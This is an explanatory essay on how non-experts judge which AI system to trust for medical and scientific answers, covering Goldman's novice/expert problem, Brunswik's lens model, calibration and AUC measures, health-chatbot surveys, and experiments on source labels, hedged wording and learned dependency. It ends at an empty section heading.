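# How non-experts choose which AI to trust for medical and scientific facts

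## What a non-expert has to judge, and how a cue is tested

Very large numbers of people now ask AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini medical and scientific questions. These products use language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Most of the people asking are non-experts, or lay users, who lack the training to check an answer in the relevant field. A physicist asking about kidneys, for example, is a non-expert. Lay users decide whether to believe an answer based on the system's name, how sure it sounds, the answer's length and layout, its citations, and whether the content seems right. Psychologists call these visible features cues.

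A man wakes with two numb fingers. One AI system attributes the numbness to a nerve he pressed in his sleep and advises him to wait a few days. Another warns that sudden numbness can be a sign of a stroke and tells him to go to an emergency department now. Both replies are fluent and give reasons. He can't examine the nerve, has read nothing about either condition, and has to act this morning. Accepting a wrong answer would be overreliance, and rejecting a right one would be underreliance, which is just as much an error. If he never believed an AI, he would avoid overreliance but reject every right answer.

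### Goldman's novice and the two experts

Philosophers studied this problem before people consulted language models. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. Goldman's novice either has no opinions in the field or does not trust them enough to judge the experts by them, whereas a scientist can judge a colleague by what the scientist already knows. John Hardwig had concluded in the 1980s that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman disagreed, arguing that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He listed five possible sources of such reasons: the arguments the experts offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who vet experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their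 track records.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes a dispute over whether a machine can take an expert's place at all. One view holds that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgements, and the other that it need only be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) side with the second, functional view, which doesn't require a system to understand anything as long as its outputs are reliably accurate. That is enough for the man with the numb fingers, who wants to know which reply is right.

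An AI gives an explanation with nearly every answer. Goldman distinguishes the esoteric statements in an expert's argument, which a novice can't verify, from the exoteric ones, which a novice can. Most of the premises that matter are esoteric, and the novice also struggles to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. The novice can still judge indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the novice may take this as an inconclusive sign that the first expert knows more. Goldman gives little weight to quick, smooth replies, because coaching can produce them. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. Language models sound polished whether their answers are right or wrong.

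Agreement looks more promising. Goldman used a little probability theory to show when it is worthless. Let X and Y stand for two advisers each asserting a claim H. How far their joint testimony should move the novice depends on how much likelier it is when H is true than when H is false, and that ratio splits into two factors:

P(X and Y, given H) / P(X and Y, given not-H) = [P(X, given H) / P(X, given not-H)] × [P(Y, given X and H) / P(Y, given X and not-H)]

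Suppose X asserts H in 80% of the cases where it is true and in 20% of those where it is false. The first factor is then 4, which raises a novice's confidence from 50% to 80%. A second adviser of the same quality, working independently, contributes another factor of 4 and raises it to 94%. If Y merely repeats X, the second factor is 1 and the novice should stay at 80%. The factor is also 1 if Y repeats X only some of the time, provided Y does so equally often when X is mistaken. Y's agreement adds support only if Y would have caught some of X's errors. In *When experts disagree*, Coady grants that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but holds that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof needs an illegitimate assumption. Similarly, a second AI system may give the same answer as the first because it learned the same mistake from the same text.

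A doctor also has a licence, which Goldman treats as a form of agreement, since certifiers pass candidates who share their methods and basic beliefs. An AI system has test scores and perhaps a regulator's clearance or a certification label, but often a user has only a friend's recommendation. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes how such assessments spread. Designers, certifiers and users each assess a system, and one party's conclusion becomes the next party's evidence. These assessments all concern the system as a whole, but *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a specific case.

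Goldman illustrates the role of an expert's interests with a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues compared published reports on new cancer drugs. Conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A novice can often find out who sponsored a study. With an AI, the equivalent facts are the developer's commercial aims and any instructions the model received before the conversation began, but users of health tools typically see no information about the developer, the data or the algorithm.

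Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, and explained how someone with no knowledge of a field can assess them. A novice can't judge now whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there can check the prediction on that day. Similarly, a novice who could not have named the right repair for a car or the right treatment for a patient can see that it worked. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right, out of thousands of possible answers, must know something about the field.

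People can learn an AI's record this way only if they find out the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with an adviser, which in most conditions was a language model. The researchers set the model to argue for the correct answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust helpful assistants more than unhelpful ones (67% of the time against 21%). Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistants persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful ones 38%. Illness is closer to the condition without feedback. If the man's fingers recover by noon, he has learned little about either system, because a brief interruption of blood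 to the brain can clear up too.

Levy's objection applies to the whole list, not just to debating skill. Agreement among experts is evidence only if they are suitably independent, but scientists depend on one another everywhere, and it takes expertise in the field to tell when they do so too much. Levy thinks people do use criteria like Goldman's and may gain knowledge by them, but only by extending trust they already have to new sources. For example, a patient who asks a trusted doctor about an AI will get a worse result if the doctor is a quack, however carefully the patient chooses. The criteria are therefore least useful to someone who doesn't know whom to trust.

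### The lens model

The novice cannot get round this alone, but someone who has the correct answers can test whether a given cue goes with the truth. Egon Brunswik's lens model has long given psychologists a framework for such tests. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) illustrates the model with a tourist in Manhattan who has to guess the heights of skyscrapers. The tourist cannot measure height directly and sees it only through a lens of cues connected with it, such as the number of floors or the size of nearby towers.

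Cue validity (Brunswik's term was "ecological validity") is how well a cue indicates the hidden quantity, in this case how closely the number of floors goes with the height. Cue use is how much weight the tourist gives the cue. Achievement is how well the tourist's guesses match the real heights. In Brunswik's scheme, validity and use are both correlations, and they can differ, as *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* explains with the example of guessing a stranger's age. For an AI answer, the hidden quantity is whether the answer is right.

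Schlicker and colleagues apply the lens model to AI systems and name four conditions for an accurate judgement: the cue must be relevant, and the user must have access to it, notice it and give it the proper weight. Each condition can fail. A human-like manner strongly raises trust, but it may have nothing to do with accuracy, because developers can give it to any system. The quality of the training data could be highly relevant, but users rarely have access to this information, or they don't notice the link to it. A cue's validity can also differ between users of the same system. In their example, a program recognises melanoma with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin, so a single advertised figure would mislead patients with at least one of these skin types.

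The tourist has a big advantage over the man with the numb fingers because the guide reveals the true height after every guess. People learn from this kind of feedback. Scholten and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 86 studies by Karelaia and Hogarth, in which participants reached high achievement even with noisy cues, though they applied their own rules inconsistently. But before people know an environment, they tend to use the cues that stand out rather than the most valid ones, and a lay user of medical AI may never get past that stage.

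### Calibration error and AUC

Researchers with an answer key can measure how well a person's confidence matches the facts. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used two such measures in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. On both, people's confidence in the answers of three older models matched the facts less well than the models' own internal confidence did.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with success. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by how sure the person was of them, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

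ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

N is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, confₘ is the average confidence in that bin, and accₘ is the share of its answers that were right. An error of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every bin. If a person is 90% sure of a group of answers and 70% of them are right, the group adds 0.20 times its share of all answers to the error. Because the formula ignores the direction of the gap, a large error may come from overconfidence, underconfidence, or a mixture.

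AUC, the area under the curve, measures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right one received the higher confidence:

AUC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers)

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Steyvers and colleagues' printed formula has no term for ties. This omission has little effect when people rate their confidence on a fine scale, but it has a large effect when a cue is either present or absent, because most pairs are then ties.

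In a hypothetical case, an AI system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. Some of the answers open with a tidy summary, which users like and take as a sign of quality.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 72 | 16 | 88 | 82% |
| Without the cue | 8 | 4 | 12 | 67% |
| All answers | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |

The summary appears on nine out of ten right answers, which makes it look like a good sign, but it also appears on eight out of ten wrong answers. If 80 of 100 answers are right, seeing the summary should raise a user's confidence from 80% to 82%. Those 100 answers form 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Only the right answer has the summary in 72 × 4 = 288 pairs, only the wrong one has it in 8 × 16 = 128, and the remaining 1,184 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (288 + 592) / 1,600 = 0.55, barely better than a coin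 toss. The cue's validity as a Brunswikian correlation is about 0.12, and a user with nothing else to go on cannot achieve more than that, however skilfully he uses it.

Acting on such a cue can do harm. A user who accepts all 100 answers makes 20 errors, all of them overreliance. A user who accepts only the answers with a summary makes 24 errors, because he still accepts 16 wrong answers and also rejects 8 right ones. Following the cue is better only if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much damage as rejecting a right one, as it will for some medical questions.

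Calibration is separate from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who is 95% sure of every answer with a summary and 50% sure of the rest has a calibration error of 0.14. If they study the table and change their confidence to 82% and 67%, the error falls to almost zero, but their AUC stays at 0.55. Someone who is 80% sure of every answer is also perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the answers are right, but can't tell which ones.

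### Trust, reliance and how studies measure them

Researchers can measure a cue's validity by counting against an answer key, but to measure its use they have to observe people. In doing so, they have measured different things under the name of trust. Strictly, trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on someone or something, while reliance is an act. Schlicker and colleagues explain why the two do not always match. A person may trust a system but still do the job themselves because the stakes are high, or follow a system without trusting it much because they are in a hurry or going along with the group. Some researchers therefore ask people for ratings, some ask what they would do, and some record whether they take the advice.

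A questionnaire designed to measure trust in AI health advice has been available since July 2026. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 to generate 60 candidate items, then cut them to ten using automated checks followed by ratings from ten experts. Five items measure trust, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and five measure distrust, such as "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks". Trust and distrust were strongly negatively correlated, but a two-factor model fitted the answers better than a one-factor model. Adding sources to an answer might therefore reduce people's distrust without increasing their trust.

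To test the scale, the researchers gave each of 385 people in the UK one of 27 descriptions of symptoms drawn from real cases. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor within days and looking after themselves, the same kind of choice the man with the numb fingers has. They then read advice produced by OpenAI's o3 model, chose again and filled in the questionnaire. Only the 146 people whose first choice differed from the AI's could show reliance by switching. Among them, trust correlated with switching at 0.35 and distrust at −0.19. An older, general questionnaire about trust in automated systems correlated less strongly with switching, at 0.24. Still, a correlation of 0.35 leaves nearly nine tenths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Participants also rated their trust after deciding, so the decision may have affected the rating, and a switch counted as reliance whether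 or not the advice was correct.

Ratings and behaviour differed more in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which students talked to GPT-4.5, a model since withdrawn. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row, with feedback each time, still persuaded 61% of participants on the fifth question, compared with the roughly 40% expected by chance. Yet when the same group was asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, their average answer was 2.5 out of 7. They knew it was often wrong, but could not say whether it had made mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them.

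The difference between the questions probably explains much of the discrepancy. The fifth question was one that each student had felt least sure about, with an average confidence of 21%. On the fourth, where students had started out confident, the same assistant persuaded only 35% of those it disagreed with. People with a poor opinion of an adviser may still follow it when they have nothing better, and their rating of the adviser will not show this. The number of students persuaded also does not show how many were wrong to change their answer, because the researchers had assigned the assistant the correct side of the last question about half the time.

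## Choosing a system: brand, medical label, habit and access

Lay users usually choose an AI system before reading any of its answers. Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan who takes weight-loss injections, asks ChatGPT about symptoms instead of calling her doctor. "I use it for anything that I'm experiencing," she told the Associated Press, in a story that PBS (2026) carried. The reporter calls this a habit that many other Americans share. Other people may rely on other cues about the system as a whole, such as a medical label, a test score, or whether it is free and available at night.

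### Who asks chatbots about health, and why

About a third of American adults now ask chatbots health questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 34% did so for at least one of eight reasons. In February and March, the health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 32% had sought advice from AI about their physical or mental health in the past year. Rock Health, a venture fund, also found 32% among 8,000 adults in December 2025, double its 2024 figure, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*.

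Estimates of how many people use AI for health information depend a good deal on what the survey asks. KFF (2026) found in May that 29% used it at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* cites a Pew survey from October 2025, in which only 7% used chatbots for health information often or extremely often and 59% never did. These figures need not conflict, since someone who asked about a single blood test last winter belongs to the third of adults who have tried it but not to the 7%. An earlier survey by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, found that about a quarter of adults used AI for health information. NORC's follow-up, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, found the largest increases among people aged 45 and over and first-time users.

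Speed is the most common reason people use AI for health information. Among those who had done so in KFF's March poll, the major reasons included getting quick or immediate information (65%), wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider (41%), and feeling more comfortable looking things up in private (36%). Only 18% said a major reason was that they thought the information was as reliable as a provider's, though 65% called this at least a minor reason. For most users, then, perceived accuracy plays some part in the decision to ask a chatbot but is not a main reason.

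Access matters more to some groups. Among users under 30, 38% told KFF that having no regular provider, or being unable to get an appointment, was a major reason for using AI, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. A third of users with household incomes below $40,000 said they could not afford a provider. In a Gallup survey from late 2025, 27% of recent users did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not, as HealthDay (2026) reports. But the typical user does have access to medical care. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults used AI for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, while the Rock Health survey found no meaningful difference by income, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant.

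Access to a doctor also affects the consequences of a mistake. A patient who rejects a chatbot's correct answer may get the same answer from a doctor the next day, but a patient without a doctor may get no advice at all. NORC found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. They may trust AI because they have few alternatives, or a dislike of doctors may explain both their trust in AI and their lack of regular care. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

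### How far users trust chatbots, and what pollsters leave out

People who use AI for health are much more likely to trust it than people who don't. In KFF's March poll, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health trusted AI tools a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. This gap could arise because good experiences build trust or because sceptics never start using AI for health. Similarly, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned than excited.

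Users also find the information helpful. Among Pew's health users, 47% called it extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% not helpful. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because an explanation of a lab result can be clear, reassuring and wrong, and many users never find out. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health then saw a doctor or other provider about it, so about four in ten did not have that check.

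People who use AI more often are also more confident that they can judge its health information. In May 2026, 69% of monthly users told KFF that they could tell true from false health information from AI, compared with 51% of people who used it occasionally or never and 56% of all adults. In 2024, by contrast, 56% of adults told KFF that they were not confident they could tell true from false information from chatbots, though that question was not limited to health. Experiments on detecting wrong advice test whether people can actually do this.

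Neither Pew nor KFF reports asking which system people use for health or why they picked it. Both treat chatbots as a single kind of source, and KFF names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude only as examples. Respondents to the Rock Health survey overwhelmingly used ChatGPT rather than the chatbots built into hospital patient portals, according to HIT Consultant, but this does not show whether they compared it with anything. A plausible explanation is that they already had it. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that about half of adults (49%) had used a chatbot for some purpose by 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Someone who already uses an assistant for recipes and emails can ask it about a rash without having to choose a medical adviser.

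### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

Experimenters can test the effect of a name directly by keeping the advice the same and changing its stated source. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg did this with 1,502 US adults in July 2025 for *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026). Each participant read three conversations in which a fictional patient asked for advice. For a third of them, the adviser was Nurse Dobson, a licensed nurse answering through an online patient portal. For another third, it was an "AI nurse", described as custom-trained on medical data, and for the rest it was ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use.

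In the low-risk conversation, the patient asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, and in the high-risk one, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Landrum and colleagues also varied whether the advice matched common expectations. For the question about eggs, the intuitive advice was to cut saturated fat, while the counterintuitive advice endorsed full-fat dairy with fewer carbohydrates. For chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care at once, while the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. They wrote the counterintuitive advice to be surprising but accurate.

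| Advice attributed to | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Should the patient take it? (1–4) | Competence of the source (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |

The human nurse did clearly better on every measure. The "AI nurse" did no better than ChatGPT despite its medical label, and the small differences between them were well within chance. Landrum and colleagues suggest several reasons. People know ChatGPT and had never heard of this AI nurse, and they may already assume that a general system is competent in medicine. Each participant also saw only one source, and people might give the label more weight if they saw a medical app and a general one side by side.

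The content of the advice mattered at least as much as its source. Participants rated intuitive advice 3.46 for credibility and counterintuitive advice 3.12, a gap about as wide as the one between the nurse and the machines. When they rated whether the patient should take the advice, intuitiveness accounted for about 5% of the variation and the source for about 1%. Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message matters more than the source, which is right for ratings of whether to take the advice but too strong for credibility, where each accounted for about 3%. Counterintuitive advice lowered ratings by much the same amount for all three sources, including the nurse.

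Risk increased the penalty for counterintuitive advice, which lost 0.20 points of credibility in the conversation about eggs and 0.48 in the one about chest pain. The advice was accurate, so these participants were marking down right answers, which is how underreliance begins. They did not reject it outright, though. When asked whether the patient should take the counterintuitive advice, they gave it an average of 3.12 out of 4 across both conversations, well on the "yes" side of the scale. It is also reasonable to be wary of advice to stay at home with chest pain, because a missed heart attack does far more harm than a wasted trip. Landrum and colleagues did not include any deliberately wrong advice, so their results cannot show how often the same wariness would have protected someone.

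In the third conversation, about egg freezing, the researchers varied the political slant of the advice. Participants found conservative-leaning advice less credible than neutral or liberal-leaning advice. The researchers had expected participants to see the AI systems as less biased than the nurse, but they did not.

The "AI nurse" label did make a difference to people sceptical of medicine. The researchers measured this scepticism, which combines doubt about doctors with confidence in looking after oneself, using statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". The more sceptical participants were, the more competent they found the AI nurse (a correlation of 0.18). For ChatGPT and the human nurse, the correlations with competence were slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero. Sceptics did find the human nurse less trustworthy and fair-minded (−0.13).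 The 0.18 correlation accounts for only about 3% of the differences in how competent people found the AI nurse, so their opinions must rest mostly on other things. Still, the people most willing to buy an "AI nurse" may be those least likely to check its advice with a doctor.

The study design probably exaggerates the effect of names because it excluded anyone who could not say which source had given the advice. Outside an experiment, people who never noticed the source would still act on the advice.

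### A human label on machine text

People still prefer answers attributed to a human professional when the attribution is false. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) took 75 health questions with answers by certified professionals and had an older model, GPT-4, write answers of similar length. In an online survey, 142 people, nine in ten of them under 35, each read six answers, either all by professionals or all by GPT-4. Three were labeled as written by a human professional and three as written by AI. Nobody told the participants that a label might be wrong.

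On a five-point scale of trust, readers gave answers labeled as human 4.04 and those labeled as AI 3.82. The actual author made a smaller difference, with GPT-4's answers scoring 3.97 and the professionals' 3.89. GPT-4's answers under a human label scored highest, at 4.07, and professionals' answers under an AI label scored lowest, at 3.76. Readers rated GPT-4's answers slightly higher under either label, though under the human label the difference could have been due to chance.

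Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison in a laboratory with 40 people, recording their eye movements, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature. A computer model used these signals to distinguish people reading human text from people reading AI text, and was right 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. It also distinguished high trust from low trust 73% of the time. Readers evidently respond to something in the text besides its label, but we can't tell from the trust scores whether they favoured the more accurate text. Before the survey, two researchers had reviewed GPT-4's answers alongside the professionals' and kept only those that both approved for length, format, relevance and lack of harmful content. Medical accuracy was not a separate criterion.

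### Habit

Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, found signs that people who habitually rely on AI are worse at telling when to doubt it. They gave 338 American students, nearly all studying business or economics, a set of real hospital discharge instructions next to a version written by the older model GPT-4o. For some students the AI version was faithful, and for others the researchers had altered important medical details in three places. They then repeated the experiment with 563 workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk, this time altering six places. Beforehand, participants answered questions about how much they relied on AI for decisions and information, a reliance the researchers call learned dependency.

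In both groups, people trusted faithful versions more than altered ones on average, but the difference shrank as dependency rose. The figures for the Mechanical Turk workers give a simple formula, with trust and dependency both on five-point scales:

extra trust in the correct version = 0.20 − 0.46 × (a person's dependency − average dependency)

Workers of average dependency trusted a correct text 0.20 points more than an incorrect one. At 0.44 points above average dependency, the difference disappears. Beyond that, the formula predicts more trust in the incorrect text, though a straight line fitted to everyone may be inaccurate for people at the extremes. Among the students, each extra point of dependency reduced the difference by 0.40.

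Catching these errors required no medical training, because the original instructions were on the same screen, so carelessness is a more likely explanation than ignorance. The researchers also bolded the important passages, including the altered ones, but this made no difference to trust in either group.

The paper's title refers to an "effect of learned dependency", but Ahmed and colleagues randomly assigned only the accuracy of the text and the bold type, not dependency. Careless readers may come to rely on AI, so the carelessness may cause the dependency rather than result from it. The questionnaires are also a weakness. The trust score for the Mechanical Turk workers included agreement with "I trust AI tools", which is an opinion about AI in general rather than the text on the screen. A worker who agrees with every statement would score as both dependent and trusting, whichever version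 they had read. In the student group, answers on trust and dependency were so closely correlated that the two scales may have measured the same thing. The study gives good reason to suspect that heavy users check less, but showing that the habit is the cause would take an experiment that follows people as the habit forms.

### Does a medical label, a price or a version number predict accuracy?

In the experiments by Landrum and Sun, the names could not have helped anyone find the right answer, because the researchers either put every name on the same advice or assigned the labels regardless of who wrote the answers. Real systems differ, and a name is a valid cue to the extent that they differ in accuracy.

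A medical label can mean different things. A developer may have trained the system further on medical text, given it a library of clinical guidelines to search, connected it to the user's records, or put a health-themed page in front of its general model. The choice between general and health-labelled systems is becoming common. Landrum and colleagues mention ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, and KFF notes that several technology companies have launched health-specific chatbots. Some of these companies say that they will not train their models on conversations with the health product. That matters for the privacy of anyone uploading a scan or a blood test, but it does not show that the answers are more accurate. The participants who gave the "AI nurse" no extra credit for being custom-trained were not making a mistake, since nobody had shown them that the training improved its answers.

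Finding out whether a medical product is more accurate than general models requires putting the same questions to both and marking the answers. The general models must be current, because developers replace them every few months, and a specialised product that was ahead of last year's general model may be behind this year's. A brand name hides these changes. "ChatGPT" has been the name for a long series of models, so a friend's experience with it two years ago probably concerns a model that the user can no longer reach.

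HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria for marking a model's reply to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 32%, while its o3 model, released in April 2025, scored 60%. Both were available under the ChatGPT name. A newer version is therefore a reasonable cue when the gap is a generation or more, but a weak one when two models were released a few weeks apart. Price is a worse cue. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, beat GPT-4o on the same test at about a twenty-fifth of the cost. A paid plan may offer a stronger model than the free plan or only more messages, and users have to read the plan's terms to find out which.

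Test scores look like the track record that Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence, with the advantage that someone else has already checked the answers. They are easy to misread, however. A HealthBench score of 60% does not mean that 60% of the answers are right. Each criterion carries points, with negative points for harmful or misleading content, and a reply's score is

points earned / most points available

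Suppose a reply to the man with numb fingers could earn 10 points for telling him to go to an emergency department, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for explaining possible causes. A reply that only sends him to hospital scores 10 out of 20, or 50%. So does a reply that asks good questions and explains the causes well but never mentions the hospital. If he is having a stroke, only the first reply helps him. An average score over thousands of such replies is even less useful for predicting which kind of failure to expect.

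OpenAI also wrote the test on which it reports its own models' results. The scores may still be accurate, and physicians supplied the criteria, but Goldman's advice to look at an expert's interests applies. A lay user can reasonably give more weight to a result from someone who sells none of the systems. Leaderboards built on preference votes are different because they rank systems by which answers people like.

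Certification labels would spare people this work if they certified that a system's answers were sound. Sun and colleagues cite a study by Scharowski and colleagues, which found that labels for AI systems, such as the Swiss Digital Trust Label, eased people's worries about privacy and data protection but not about how well the system performs. A certificate is evidence only of what the certifier examined, so it is a mistake to conclude from a badge for careful data handling that a system's medical advice is sound.

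Choosing well is still worth the trouble. Suppose system A gives the right answer 90% of the time and system B 80% of the time, and each answers the same 100 questions. A user who picks A gets 10 wrong answers instead of 20. If all 200 answers were pooled, the system's name would separate right from wrong with an AUC of 0.60, somewhat better than guessing. But a user who has settled on A sees only A's answers, so the name can't help identify the 10 wrong ones. To find those, the user has to examine the content of the answers.

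## Confident and hedged wording

A reply to the man with the numb fingers could begin "You pressed on a nerve in your sleep" or "I'm not sure, but you may have pressed on a nerve in your sleep". Words that mark doubt, such as "I'm not sure" and "may", are hedges. Unlike a system's name, hedges can vary from one answer to the next, so they could help a user find the 10 wrong answers among system A's 100. Readers respond to hedges, but models are much less reliable at putting them on the wrong answers.

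### How readers respond to doubt

Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In a trivia task reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), nobody relied on answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% of people relied on "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% relied on "I am certain it's". All the reported percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Differences between similar phrases may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the doubtful and certain phrases is far too wide for that. Real answers also give reasons, which may matter more than the opening words. Denecke and Gabarron found that tone mattered little.

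Steyvers and colleagues tested the wording of AI models' explanations. They had 301 US residents each read 40 answers and estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some participants read multiple-choice answers by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, both from 2023, while others read short trivia answers by GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

Participants saw the models' explanations but not their internal confidence. The researchers calculated this confidence from the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next piece of text as it writes. For a multiple-choice question, they took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, scaled them to add up to 1, and used the figure for the letter the model had chosen. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

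In the first experiment, 122 participants read ordinary explanations. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' judgments. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that participants did not get from the explanations. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging answers about it.

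Readers were also overconfident, especially about the multiple-choice answers. The researchers' choice of questions can't explain most of this. They picked questions from across the range of the models' internal confidence, which made GPT-3.5's set harder than the full collection (55% right, against 63%). But PaLM 2's accuracy was almost the same on both sets, at 50% and 51%, and its readers had the largest calibration error, 0.29.

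The second experiment, with the other 179 participants, used nine styles of explanation. The researchers told each model to write that it was not sure, somewhat sure or sure, and to give its reasons at length, briefly or not at all. Readers' confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure" for all three models.

Readers also had more confidence in short explanations than in bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", and more still in long explanations. Depending on the model, a typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words and a short one 24 to 34, while bare statements had about 9. The longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference.

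Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Each style had appeared regardless of internal confidence, so the researchers kept only the ratings where the two matched, rather than having anyone read a matched set of explanations. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" at an internal confidence of 0.65 or below, "somewhat sure" above 0.65 and up to 0.75, and "sure" above 0.75.

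| Model | AUC of internal confidence | Readers' AUC, ordinary explanations | Readers' AUC, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Readers' calibration error also fell, from 0.26 to 0.15 for GPT-3.5. These figures are somewhat too favorable, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings. The AUC for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, still better than with ordinary explanations. A simulation also can't show how readers would behave after weeks of using a model whose hedges they had learned to trust.

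In the multiple-choice groups, participants also had to answer each question themselves. Matched wording helped them tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones but did not change their own accuracy. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. A patient may be better off, since someone who doubts an AI's advice can often ask a pharmacist or a doctor.

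Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, chose yes-or-no medical questions that they did not expect people to be able to answer unaided, and put them to 404 participants. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers, with links to sources, from a fictional AI search engine. One of these groups saw answers without hedges. In another, some answers began with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", and in the third, some began with impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…".

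People who saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. An unplanned analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges, such as "it's not clear", had similar but weaker effects, which could have been due to chance. Readers may have taken the impersonal wording less as a warning because it could mean that doctors don't know either, while the first-person wording clearly refers to the system's own doubt.

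Accuracy probably improved because the hedges prompted people to look elsewhere, for instance at the linked sources. The hedges themselves gave no clue about which answers were wrong, since the researchers varied them at random and used them on both right and wrong answers. If this explanation is correct, even an uninformative hedge can help someone who has the time and means to check, but it would not help the man with the numb fingers if he had to decide from the answer alone. Microsoft now recommends first-person hedges in its design advice, citing this study, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them on actual users.

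### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

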